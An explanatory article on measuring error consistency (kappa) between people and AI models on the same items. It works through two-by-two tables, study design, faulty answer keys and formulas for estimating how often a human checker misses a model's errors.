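# Measuring whether people and AI models make the same mistakes with item-level error consistency

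## What error consistency measures and why accuracy cannot show it

Error consistency is a statistic for comparing two decision makers on the same set of questions. A researcher records whether each one answered each question correctly, then calculates whether the two fail together more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Vision scientists developed the measure to compare people with image-recognition software, and researchers now apply it to language models too. It is useful when a person checks a model's work before anyone relies on it. The check helps only on items the model gets wrong, so its value depends largely on how well the person does on those items.

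Suppose a person checks a model's answers to 1,000 yes/no questions by answering them all without seeing the model's output, then looking again wherever the two differ. The person and the model are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the model doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the person, the person also gets a tenth of the model's 100 missed questions wrong, so the check misses 10 errors, or 1% of the answers. If both get the same 100 questions wrong, their answers never differ, and the check misses all 100 errors, or 10% of the answers. Both have 90% accuracy in either case, so accuracy can't show whether they make the same mistakes.

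When one model checks another, their accuracies also don't show how often both will make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of one model that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another that wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims. If the worse model makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either model's accuracy. People who use one model to check another assume that the two fail differently, and Gorbett and colleagues observe that almost nobody tests this assumption.

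### The two-by-two table

The missing information fits in a table with four cells. On any item (a question, image, case or piece of work that both the person and the model answer), both are right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses this table for pairs of language models and credits it to Kuncheva and Whitaker, who in 2003 catalogued measures of diversity for groups of classifiers that vote. Kim calls the cells where only one is right "split outcomes". The cell where both are wrong is shared failure, or "double-fault" in the older literature.

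Here are four ways to fill in the table for the person and the model above. In every column, each of them gets 900 of the 1,000 items right.

| | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 810 | 840 | 900 |
| Only the human right | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
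| Observed agreement | 80% | 82% | 88% | 100% |
| Error consistency (κ) | −0.11 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Kim sets out an identity that explains why accuracy cannot separate the columns. The average error rate of a pair always equals the share of shared failures plus half the share of split outcomes. That is 1% plus half of 18% in the second column and 10% plus zero in the last, so both average 10%. Accuracy determines this total but not how it divides between shared failures and split outcomes. Once the two accuracies are known, one more number is enough to fill in the whole table, and error consistency is one way of reporting that number.

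Observed agreement is the share of items on which two parties are both right or both wrong. It cannot show by itself whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate parties agree on most items whatever their errors look like. Two parties who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items, and at 99% accuracy they agree on about 98%. These figures are the expected agreement, which is the average share of items on which two parties with given accuracies would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent. People often call this chance agreement, meaning that the errors coincide by accident, not that anyone is guessing.

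Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest excess possible. In the third column, the pair agrees on 88% of items, compared with 82% expected by chance. The excess is 6 points out of a possible 18, so κ is 1/3. A value of 0 means the errors are independent, 1 means they fall on exactly the same items, and a negative value means the two share fewer errors than expected by chance.

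*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete interpretation of κ for two parties of equal accuracy. If one party copied some of its responses from the other and produced the rest independently, at the same accuracy, κ would equal the share copied. The third column fits this interpretation. Someone who copied a third of the model's answers would repeat about 33 of its 100 errors and fail by chance on a tenth of the other 67, making about 40 shared errors. The copying is hypothetical and illustrates how much two records depend on each other. The interpretation is less simple when the accuracies differ. If neither party makes any errors, κ is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

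### Where the measure came from

The idea of looking at single items predates the statistic's present use and comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli give rise to perception. It arose in particular from a standard hearing task in which a listener hears a burst of noise and reports whether it contains a faint tone. Experimenters typically played a new noise on every trial and averaged the results. In 1964 David Green called this kind of work "molar" and contrasted it with a "molecular" psychophysics, which would predict a listener's response to each individual stimulus.

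Nobody has quite managed that. *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible noise maskers* (Evilsizer, Gilkey and colleagues, 2002) explains that a listener's responses depend on earlier trials and also vary for internal reasons that the experimenter cannot observe. Researchers therefore settled for what Green called a "quasimolecular" approach, in which they play each of a small set of fixed noises many times and analyse the responses noise by noise. Evilsizer and colleagues did this with 25 noises and four listeners. How often a listener reported a tone differed reliably from one noise to the next, and the pattern in the first half of a listener's trials correlated with the pattern in the second half.

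*Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers* (Wright and Saberi, 1999) shows what an average can hide. Four listeners had to pick which of two intervals contained a tone, with a different masking sound in each interval. When the tone was faint, most of them responded more to the masking sounds than to the tone, and chose the interval with a masking sound they favoured. Their scores were artificially high when the tone was in that interval and artificially low when it was not. An average over all the trials would have given a middling score and hidden this habit.

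Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same cases into categories, often with no answer key. It corrects their agreement for chance. Bland's *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows why this is needed with a panel that judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases, but two members who each called 80% of the operations appropriate, with no common basis for their judgements, would agree on 68% by chance. In another of Bland's examples, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent. Cohen's correction was widely adopted, and in 1999 *Beyond kappa*, by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, reviewed numerous extensions of it.

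Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, brought the two lines together. They applied kappa to records of which pictures people and image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category such as "car" or "dog") got right when both had seen the same pictures. They did not present the method as entirely new, but they objected that most earlier comparisons of human and machine errors had pooled over trials, for instance by counting how often each category was mistaken for each of the others, and so remained molar in Green's sense.

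Error consistency compares whether each answer was right or wrong, not the answers themselves, and this changes what counts as agreement. If a person takes a cat for a dog and the model takes it for a bear, Cohen's original method counts a disagreement, but error consistency counts an agreement because both are wrong. The calculation therefore ignores the number of answer options and whether two wrong answers were the same. The name can also mislead, since κ includes the items that both get right. Geirhos and colleagues defend it on the ground that people and good classifiers are right most of the time, so their few errors are informative and their shared successes add little.

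### What shared errors can and cannot establish about strategy

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether two decision makers use the same strategy, by which they mean the same procedure for getting from input to answer. Equal accuracy is poor evidence of a shared strategy, and it gets poorer as both approach a perfect score. If people and a classifier recognised objects in the same way, they should find the same pictures hard.

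Shared errors are thus a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a shared strategy. The paper's example is Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always produce identical output, so no comparison of outputs could tell them apart. More ordinarily, different strategies can share errors because some items are hard for almost any method. A person and a classifier with nothing in common may both misclassify a badly smudged photograph, and that shared error will still raise their κ.

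Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies different strategies, but this holds only for systematic errors, which would recur if the same item were shown again. Two people who look at pictures in the same way but lose concentration at random moments will fail on different pictures, so their κ will fall towards zero even though they share a strategy. Green faced the same problem with the listener's internal variability. This is one reason to compare the score between a person and a model with the score between two people.

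Recent systems still differ from people in ways that overall accuracy does not show. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and language-model agents searched document collections with similar accuracy, but κ between them was only 0.06 to 0.24. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, while the order was reversed for models.

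### Judging a human check

A vision scientist who wants a model of human sight hopes for a high κ, but a high κ is a problem for an employer who pays a checker (a person who reviews a model's output before it is used) to catch the model's mistakes. The employer needs the checker to be right on the items the model gets wrong. The cause of the overlap also matters less to the employer, because the checker misses the error whether the two share a shortcut or were given the same smudged photograph. The distinction between "necessary" and "sufficient" therefore matters much less here.

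Although accuracy cannot show how much errors overlap, error rates still matter. κ alone does not measure them, and a checker who is often wrong is a weak safeguard at any κ. If the person in the table were replaced by someone who is right only half the time and whose errors are independent of the model's, κ would be 0. Yet this person would fail on 50 of the model's 100 errors, more than the 40 in the column where κ was 0.33. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern among models. Pairing models from different families, which generally means different developers, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of measurements on the models' internal activations, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

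A larger complication is that solving an item is different from checking someone else's answer to it. Error consistency is calculated from answers that people and models produce themselves. The person in the opening example checked the model by solving every item from scratch, without looking at its output, but most checkers read the model's answer, look for mistakes and decide whether to flag it.

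A person who can't solve an item may still catch a model's error on it, and being able to solve an item doesn't guarantee catching the error. Few people can say offhand which two primes multiply to 8,051, but if a model answers 73 and 107, they can work out by hand in a minute that the product is 7,811. Conversely, a reader who could easily have found the renewal date in a contract can accept a fluent summary that gets it wrong, because the sentence sounded right and nothing prompted them to check the original.

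The conditional error rate is the share of the model's wrong items that the human, working alone, also gets wrong. The miss rate is a separate measure, the share of the model's errors that a checker who sees the output fails to flag. The two rates were equal in the yes/no example because the person answered without seeing the model's answer and then followed up every mismatch. In ordinary review either could be larger, and only an experiment that shows people the model's actual output can determine which. The same caution applies when one model checks another. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims independently, and they warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that the other has written.

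## Collecting answers from people and models that can be compared

The way researchers collect answers can greatly change how models compare with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about pictures under four conditions. The picture stayed up for either 80 milliseconds or as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before or after it. People got 67% right when they saw the picture briefly and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 scored above 67% but only 6 scored above 81%.

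### Conditions that match the real check

The person and the model need to answer the same items, with the same wording, answer options and marking rules. Kang and colleagues cut every question to two options, then restored the original options (up to five) for 192 of them. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26, so comparing a person's answers in one format with a model's answers in another tells us little.

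Giving people and models the same information takes more care. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, people got at most 61% right, although its creators had reported a human score of about 99%. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see at any display size they used. A checker who can zoom in would not make those errors.

The tools people are given also affect their errors. In the document-search study, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people used the same keyword search engine as the software agents and got 82% of the questions right. People who received the relevant pages directly got 99% right. Nearly all the human errors with the search engine therefore came from having to search, and they would not predict the errors of a checker who starts with the right page open.

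Giving people and models the same tools suits a study of how they search. A study meant to predict how well a human check will work should instead give people whatever the real checkers will have, even if the model lacks it. If paralegals will have the contract open and ten minutes to check each summary, the researcher should recruit paralegals and give them the contract and ten minutes per summary. Kang and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults, mostly through a website for paid research participants. This is reasonable for a study of everyday photographs, but these participants' answers would not show how radiologists read X-rays.

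Asking a model to play the part of a person does not replace recruiting people. Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what someone would answer under a given viewing condition, such as a brief glimpse. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers but did not bring them closer to people's answers. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models to act as weak, average or strong students and got inconsistent results.

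### Independent answers in a random order

People should answer before they see any model output. Otherwise some will adopt the model's answers, and κ will reflect that influence as well as any errors they would have made alone. Participants working at home may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone, which has the same effect.

A study that also measures the miss rate should use different people for that part, or at least different items, because someone who has already solved a problem can compare their own answer with the model's. Most checkers don't have an answer of their own to compare.

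The order of the items matters because people get tired. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each participant. If everyone sees them in the same order, everyone will make extra mistakes on the last few dozen, and those mistakes will coincide for reasons unrelated to the items. A model that receives each item in a fresh session isn't affected by the order, so a fixed order mainly raises κ between people and makes the model look less like them than it is.

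### Full answers as well as marks

κ ignores whether two wrong answers were the same, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, regard as a flaw. A researcher who saves the answers themselves can also report the same-wrong-answer rate, which is the share of jointly failed items on which both gave the identical wrong answer. Full answers also make it possible to mark everything again if the answer key turns out to contain mistakes.

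Models can lose marks for answering in the wrong format. Participants in *HumanVQA* couldn't, because they pressed one of two keys, but some models wrote whole sentences when the prompt asked for a single letter. Kang and colleagues dropped the prompts that caused this and counted the few remaining unusable outputs as wrong. Many such outputs would have lowered κ by adding model errors with no human counterpart. Storing unusable outputs under their own code lets later readers see how much they affect the results.

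### One person or a panel, one run or many

Kang and colleagues compared each model with a majority vote of between four and nine people. Voting removes most lapses. If five people each fail 20% of items independently, the majority is wrong on only about 6%. But if most of them share a misconception, the majority will still be wrong. The majority's answers are therefore more accurate than a typical person's, and the remaining errors are mostly ones that people have in common.

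A majority vote is useful for learning which items mislead people in general, but not for predicting what one checker will do, because it can hide individual lapses that also let errors through. To predict one checker's errors, the researcher should calculate κ between the model and each person separately, then average the results. A vote also needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can affect the findings. Kang and colleagues counted ties as correct and found that eight of 14 models in one family had errors most like those of people who read the question first and took their time. When they dropped the tied items instead, the number fell to five.

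In the document-search study, the organisers divided 500 questions into 20 batches and reported the answers as one human baseline. If different people answered different batches, that baseline doesn't represent any one person, and its κ with a model depends partly on who got which batch.

Models also vary from run to run, unless the researcher sets them to always pick the most likely output. A single run at the settings used in practice is a fair sample of what a checker will receive, but it can't separate recurring errors from one-off errors. Running the model several times shows how often it fails each item, and the researcher can then calculate κ for each run and average the results. Taking a majority vote over the runs would create a different and usually more accurate system, so it makes sense only if people will use the model that way. Small changes in the wording of the prompt also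 alter answers, so Kang and colleagues averaged over as many as five versions.

At least two people must answer every item so that a human-model κ can be compared with the human-human ceiling, which is the κ between two people on the same items under the same conditions. People don't all make the same mistakes, so a κ of 1 is not a realistic target for a model. In one of the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the ceiling was only 0.33. Kang and colleagues compared each participant with the majority of the others and got 0.37 after a glimpse and 0.63 when people read the question first and took their time. Their best models reached about 0.4 with the human majority, which is well short of 0.63 but would look fully human against a ceiling of 0.37.

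The ceiling is a reference point that a model can exceed. Lapses in concentration lower a person's κ with everyone else, so a model that shared people's misconceptions but had no lapses could agree with the majority more closely than most individuals do. The model's κ and the ceiling also need to come from the same kind of comparison. Two individuals usually agree less than an individual and a majority do, so a model compared with the majority will look too human if the ceiling comes from pairs of individuals.

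### Items that leave room for errors

κ tells us nothing without errors on both sides. If the person gets every item right, κ is 0 however many the model gets wrong. Very hard items cause a different problem, because luck then decides which answers are right and lucky guesses don't coincide. Klein and colleagues advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%, and collecting at least 1,000 answers from each party.

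κ depends on the mixture of easy and hard items, and an employer's checkers face whatever mixture comes in. Suppose a person and a model each fail 1% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, independently within each group. κ is 0 within each group but 0.16 in an equal mixture of the two, because both make nearly all their errors on the hard items. A researcher can add hard items to get enough errors, but should then weight the results to match the proportions of easy and hard items in the real work.

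Filtering the questions distorts the comparison more. Benchmark builders often drop questions that people fail, to show that the task is solvable, or keep questions that models fail, so that the test stays hard for longer. The next table applies each filter in its extreme form to the earlier example of partly shared errors.

| Items kept | Both right | Only the human right | Only the model right | Both wrong | κ | Conditional error rate |
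|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 840 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Those the human solves | 840 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Those the model fails | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40% |

Keeping only the items that the person solves removes every shared failure, so the person appears able to catch every model error. Keeping only the items that the model fails also forces κ to 0, because the model's results no longer vary, but it doesn't change the person's error rate on those items. Someone assessing a human check can still use such a set if they ignore κ. In practice, dataset builders usually filter with different people and models from those in the later comparison, so the distortion is milder and harder to work out.

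The builders of the document-search test chose its 500 questions using results from 16 models. They reserved a fifth of the set for questions that at most a tenth of the models solved, and filled the rest with questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. A question separates models well when models that answer it correctly also tend to answer the others correctly, so this method favours questions on which models tend to succeed or fail together. This selection may explain some of the gap between the κ of about 0.43 for pairs of similarly accurate models and the κ of 0.24 between people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

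### Wrong answer keys

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes an item as having a "bad key" when the answer labelled correct is wrong. If a person and a model both give the right answer to such an item, both are marked wrong, and their correct answers are counted as a shared error.

A few items with wrong answer keys are enough to produce a noticeable κ. Suppose two solvers each fail 10% of 1,000 items independently, except that 20 of the items have a wrong key and both solvers are marked wrong on all 20.

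| | 980 items with a correct key | 20 items with a wrong key | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked right | 793.8 | 0 | 793.8 |
| Only one marked right | 176.4 | 0 | 176.4 |
| Both marked wrong | 9.8 | 20 | 29.8 |

Each solver now has 118 recorded errors, 98 real and 20 caused by the key. Observed agreement is 82.4%. Two independent solvers with 88.2% accuracy would agree on 79.2% of items, so κ is 3.2 points of a possible 20.8, or about 0.15, when the true value is 0. The conditional error rate is distorted even more. The human appears to fail on 25% of the items the model gets wrong, when the real share is 10%.

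Errors in the answer key distort κ more as the solvers improve, because they account for a larger share of the solvers' apparent mistakes. Comparisons between strong models and experts are therefore affected most. With the same 20 wrong keys and solvers who truly fail only 2% of items, κ is about 0.5.

Many benchmark items are faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used 997 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, 88 of which earlier reviewers had judged invalid. The causes were wrong keys, ambiguous wording, and grading that rejected correct responses even though the key was right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add that builders often copy questions from older benchmarks, including their mistakes. A similar κ on two benchmarks is therefore weak confirmation if both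 inherited the same keys.

The audit can be short. In the worked example, the 20 bad items are among only 30 that both solvers appear to fail, so a reviewer can find them all without reading the other 970. The best items to check first are those on which both solvers gave the same answer but the key has a different one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a public table of 71 models' results on 13,868 multiple-choice questions, includes a good candidate. None of the models matched the key on one constitutional law question, and five of the six whose answers are shown chose B instead of the key's D. The models may share a misconception, so the pattern doesn't prove the key wrong, but a lawyer should check the question.

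The reviewer should know the subject and answer the item before seeing the key or either solver's response. If the key is wrong, the researcher corrects it and rescores every response. The researcher removes any item with no single defensible answer but keeps a hard item with a correct key, even if both solvers did badly on it. In the document-search study, a review of questions that no model had solved or that no person had solved led to replacing under 1% of the reference answers and extending under 5%, mostly with optional detail.

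Auditing only the shared failures, though, would miss real shared errors that a wrong key hides. If the person and the model both make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, the item looks like a shared success. This is the kind of error that a human check would miss, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of the items that both got right and of the items that only one got right.

When many models have answered the same items, statistics can suggest which items may be faulty. On a sound item, solvers who do well overall should do better than those who do badly overall. Truong and colleagues flagged items that broke this pattern on nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of those they reviewed. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items across seven benchmarks, 95% were mislabelled.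 Both methods still need an expert to check the items, because an item that misleads only stronger solvers would produce the same pattern as a wrong answer key.

### Where to find item-level records

Records of models' answers are fairly easy to find. The Stanford table is one example, but it has no human answers, and its most accurate model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is far behind current systems. Truong and colleagues have also published their data.

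Exams are the main source of human answers. Test makers try out new questions on real candidates before using them, and some have released the results. Li and colleagues used 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students, and 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests. Such data show item difficulty, which is how often a given population fails an item. Researchers can use them to check whether models fail the questions that many students fail, but not to calculate κ, which requires one person's answers across many items. For the SAT, the American college admission test, Li and colleagues had only the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard".

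Individual people's answers are much rarer, and so are matching records from the models compared with them. Klein and colleagues wanted to check the rankings on Brain-Score, a benchmark that scores vision models partly by their κ with people, but nobody had kept the models' full responses. The document-search test keeps its answers hidden so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Goel and colleagues have asked developers to publish a model's answer to every item along with its score.

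Reports often omit basic facts about human participants. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on visual question-answering benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human results. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one report stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Kang and colleagues plan to release every participant's responses and the models' outputs, which would let others calculate κ for individual people.

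## Computing the score and what it implies for a checker

Anyone can compute error consistency by hand from the four counts in a two-by-two table. In this example, a person and a model answered the same 1,000 items, and the model was slightly more accurate.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 798 | 52 | 850 |
| Human wrong | 102 | 48 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

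The human's error rate, written e_H, is 150 out of 1,000, or 0.15. The model's error rate, e_M, is 0.10. The two match on 846 items:

observed agreement = (798 + 48) / 1,000 = 0.846

Expected agreement depends only on the error rates. If the errors were independent, both would be right on 0.85 × 0.90 of the items and both wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 of them:

expected agreement = (1 − e_H)(1 − e_M) + e_H·e_M = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

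These two figures give κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.066 / 0.22 = 0.30

Geirhos and colleagues give the same formulas, with accuracies in place of error rates.

Counting disagreements gives the same κ and may be easier to picture. A pair with these accuracies but independent errors would disagree on 22% of the items, or 220. This pair disagrees on 154, which is 30% fewer, so κ is 0.30. Kang and colleagues estimate the expected disagreements by simulating 100 responders for each model, which have exactly the model's accuracy but make their errors on randomly chosen items. Dividing the model's disagreements with people by the average for these responders gives roughly 1 − κ.

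Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, use a shortcut for averaging κ over several people. They compared 45 models with ten people who had identified objects from silhouettes, and gave each picture a human score equal to the share of the ten who got it right. This gives exactly the same observed agreement as averaging over individuals. The chance correction differs slightly because the ten were not equally accurate, but this never changed κ by more than 0.013. Unlike a majority vote, the shortcut keeps individual lapses in the score. It left the human-human ceiling almost unchanged, at 0.487 for one person against the other nine and 0.489 for pairs of people.

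### From κ to the conditional error rate

In the table, the human also fails on 48 of the 100 items the model gets wrong, so the human's conditional error rate is 48%. If the errors were independent, it would be 15%, the same as the human's error rate on everything else.

Many papers publish κ and the two accuracies but not the table. These three numbers are enough to recover the conditional error rate. Let b be the share of items that both get wrong. The share that both get right is then 1 − e_H − e_M + b, because subtracting both error rates removes the shared failures twice. Adding the two shares gives

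observed agreement = 1 − e_H − e_M + 2b

Multiplying out the formula for expected agreement gives something very similar:

expected agreement = 1 − e_H − e_M + 2·e_H·e_M

The difference between them is 2(b − e_H·e_M), and therefore

κ = 2(b − e_H·e_M) / (e_H + e_M − 2·e_H·e_M)

Solving for b and dividing by e_M, since the conditional error rate is b as a share of the model's errors, gives

conditional error rate = e_H + κ(e_H + e_M − 2·e_H·e_M) / (2·e_M)

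For the table, this is 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.22 / 0.20 = 0.15 + 0.33 = 0.48, or 48%. Independent errors would produce the 0.15, and the overlap adds the 0.33.

The quantity b − e_H·e_M is the covariance between the two sets of errors, which measures how far they vary together, so Athreya and Malladi describe κ as a rescaled covariance. The same term appears in a much older analysis of human checks. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. The probability that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it plus the covariance. If the covariance is positive, the reader tends to miss the same cancers as the software, which makes the software less useful than its accuracy suggests. A negative covariance means that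 each tends to do better on cases that are harder for the other.

If the two error rates are equal, the formula becomes much simpler. With e for both,

conditional error rate = e + κ(1 − e)

In the document-search study, people got 82% of the questions right, and the highest κ between people and a model was 0.24. For a model that was also right 82% of the time, this κ would imply a conditional error rate of 0.18 + 0.24 × 0.82, or about 38%. This conversion requires κ and the accuracies to come from the same set of answers. Some studies calculate κ separately under many conditions and publish only the average. Using that average in the formula with overall accuracies can give a misleading result.

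κ is the same whichever party comes first, but the conditional error rate is not. The human fails on 48% of the model's errors, while the model fails on only 48 of the human's 150 errors, or 32%. A person who checks a model should use the first figure. The second matters when a model checks a person.

The human fails on 48% of the items the model got wrong and on 102 of the 900 it got right, or about 11.3%. Strigini and colleagues use this split to calculate the overall error rate: 48% of one tenth of the items plus 11.3% of the other nine tenths makes 15%. They also warn against assuming that a person who sees a machine's output will have the same error rates as when working alone, which is another reason to keep the conditional error rate and the miss rate separate.

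### Limits that the accuracies impose

κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. The formula shows why κ is undefined when both parties are perfect: expected agreement is 1, so it divides zero by zero. When only one is perfect, observed and expected agreement both equal the other party's accuracy, and κ is exactly 0.

A κ of 0 can therefore occur when a human check works very differently. If the errors are independent, a human with a 15% error rate also fails on 15% of the items the model missed. If the human made no errors, they solved every item the model missed. If the model made no errors, the human has nothing to catch, and the human's error rate on the model's missed items can't be calculated.

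Unequal accuracies also cap κ. Geirhos and colleagues show that the proportion of items on which two parties agree can be at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. In the main table the difference is 0.05. Even if the human failed on all 100 items the model got wrong, the pair would still disagree on the human's other 50 errors. The highest possible agreement is thus 0.95, and the highest possible κ is (0.95 − 0.78) / 0.22, or about 0.77. If the errors never coincided, agreement would be at its minimum of 0.75 and κ would be −0.14.

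The cap complicates comparisons with the human-human ceiling. Two people often have similar accuracies, so the cap on their κ is high. The cap is lower when a model is much more or less accurate than the people it is compared with. Klein and colleagues point out that a model may get a lower κ with people because it is more accurate, even if it works in the same way. Researchers should always report both accuracies alongside κ.

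### Why a low κ can hide heavy overlap

The cap matters most when the model rarely errs. Take a model that is wrong on 2% of items, a human who is wrong on 15%, and a κ of 0.10. Kang and colleagues interpret κ with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which anything from 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for their cut-offs. The formula gives

conditional error rate = 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.164 / 0.04 = 0.56

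On 10,000 items, the human would fail on 112 of the model's 200 errors. Independent errors would have led to 30.

κ is so low because the human makes 1,500 errors and the model only 200. At least 1,300 of the human's errors must fall on items the model gets right, and each of them counts as a disagreement. These disagreements say nothing about how the human does on the model's errors, but they hold κ down. In this example κ can't exceed about 0.21 even if the human fails on every single item the model gets wrong.

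The next table keeps the human's error rate at 15% and lowers the model's.

| Model's error rate | κ if the human fails on half of the model's errors | Highest possible κ | Conditional error rate if κ is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.77 | 26% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 56% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 94% |

In every row of the second column, the human solves the same share of the items the model misses, yet κ falls from 0.41 to 0.04. Someone tracking κ over successive versions of a model could easily conclude that its errors were becoming less like the human's.

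If the error rates are swapped, so that the human is wrong on 2% of items and the model on 15%, a κ of 0.10 implies a conditional error rate of only about 7%. The cap is still 0.21. The same κ of 0.10 could therefore describe a human who would solve nearly everything the model gets wrong or one who would solve less than half of it, and an employer needs the error rates to tell which.

A stronger model can still leave fewer undetected errors overall. Suppose that the human answers every item separately and follows up every mismatch, as in the yes/no example at the start. After the check, 4.8% of all answers would still be wrong in the main table, compared with 1.12% with the stronger model. But the human removes a smaller share of the stronger model's errors (44% instead of 52%), and an employer who assumed independence would have expected only 0.3% of answers to be wrong, when the actual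 rate is almost four times that.

Small errors in κ also matter more as the model improves. Raising κ by 0.01 raises the conditional error rate by 1.1 percentage points in the main table, but by 4.1 points for the 2% model. For the 2% model, an uncertainty of ±0.05 in κ would therefore make the conditional error rate uncertain by about ±20 points, so counting the shared failures directly is much better if the records are available.

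### κ as a share of copied answers

The copying interpretation by Klein and colleagues, in which κ is the share of copied results when accuracies are equal, explains the simple formula for equal error rates. When the other party makes errors, the copier repeats the share κ of them and fails at the ordinary rate e on the rest. Its error rate on the items the other party gets wrong is therefore κ + (1 − κ)e, or e + κ(1 − e).

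When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor. Writing e_R for the error rate of the reference party, meaning the one whose results the other copies,

κ = copied share × 2·e_R(1 − e_R) / (e_H + e_M − 2·e_H·e_M)

If the model in the main table is the reference, the factor is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82, so the copied share is 0.30 / 0.82, or about 37%. The human repeats about 37 of the model's 100 errors by copying. On the other 63, the human must fail about 18% of the time to have an overall error rate of 15%. That adds about 11 shared errors, for the total of 48 in the table.

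The copied share depends on which one copies the other. With the human as the reference, the factor is 0.255 / 0.22, or about 1.16, and the copied share is only 26%. For a human who checks a model, using the model as the reference is more informative. The copied share then equals the gap between the human's error rate on items the model gets wrong and on items it gets right (48% and 11% in the table). With the 2% model and a κ of 0.10, the copied share is 42%, which gives a much better idea of the overlap than κ does.

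The correction factor is 1 when the reference party is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers comparing several models with people use the people as the reference and choose items on which they score 50%. κ then equals the copied share for every model, whatever its accuracy. This works well in vision research, where experimenters can blur or distort pictures until people fail often enough. It works less well for an employer, because items that people get wrong half the time are much harder than those most checkers face.

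### Putting an interval around κ

κ varies between sets of items, even sets of the same kind. Researchers usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap, which creates new sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. Klein and colleagues apply it to κ as follows.

1. List the items, and next to each one record whether the human was right and whether the model was right.
2. Draw an item at random, note both results, and put it back. Repeat until the new list is as long as the original. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
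3. Calculate κ from the new list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting values and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

The two results for an item must be drawn together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap that κ measures. Expected agreement must also be recalculated for every list, as Athreya and Malladi stress, because the accuracies vary between lists. For the main table, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.38.

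When there are many items, a formula for the interval can replace the resampling. A correct one has existed since 1969, but Geirhos and colleagues note that many papers still use Cohen's 1960 formula, which statisticians later showed to be wrong. It treats expected agreement as a known number instead of an estimate. For the main table, it would give an interval of about 0.20 to 0.40, which is too wide.

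This bootstrap covers uncertainty about the items only. It treats the people and the model as fixed, so the interval shows how the score might vary if the same person answered new questions. To cover variation between people too, the researcher needs answers from a good number of people and should draw people at random as well as items. Related items should be drawn together. For example, if a test has ten questions about each of 100 contracts, the researcher should draw whole contracts, because a person who misreads one contract may get several questions wrong.

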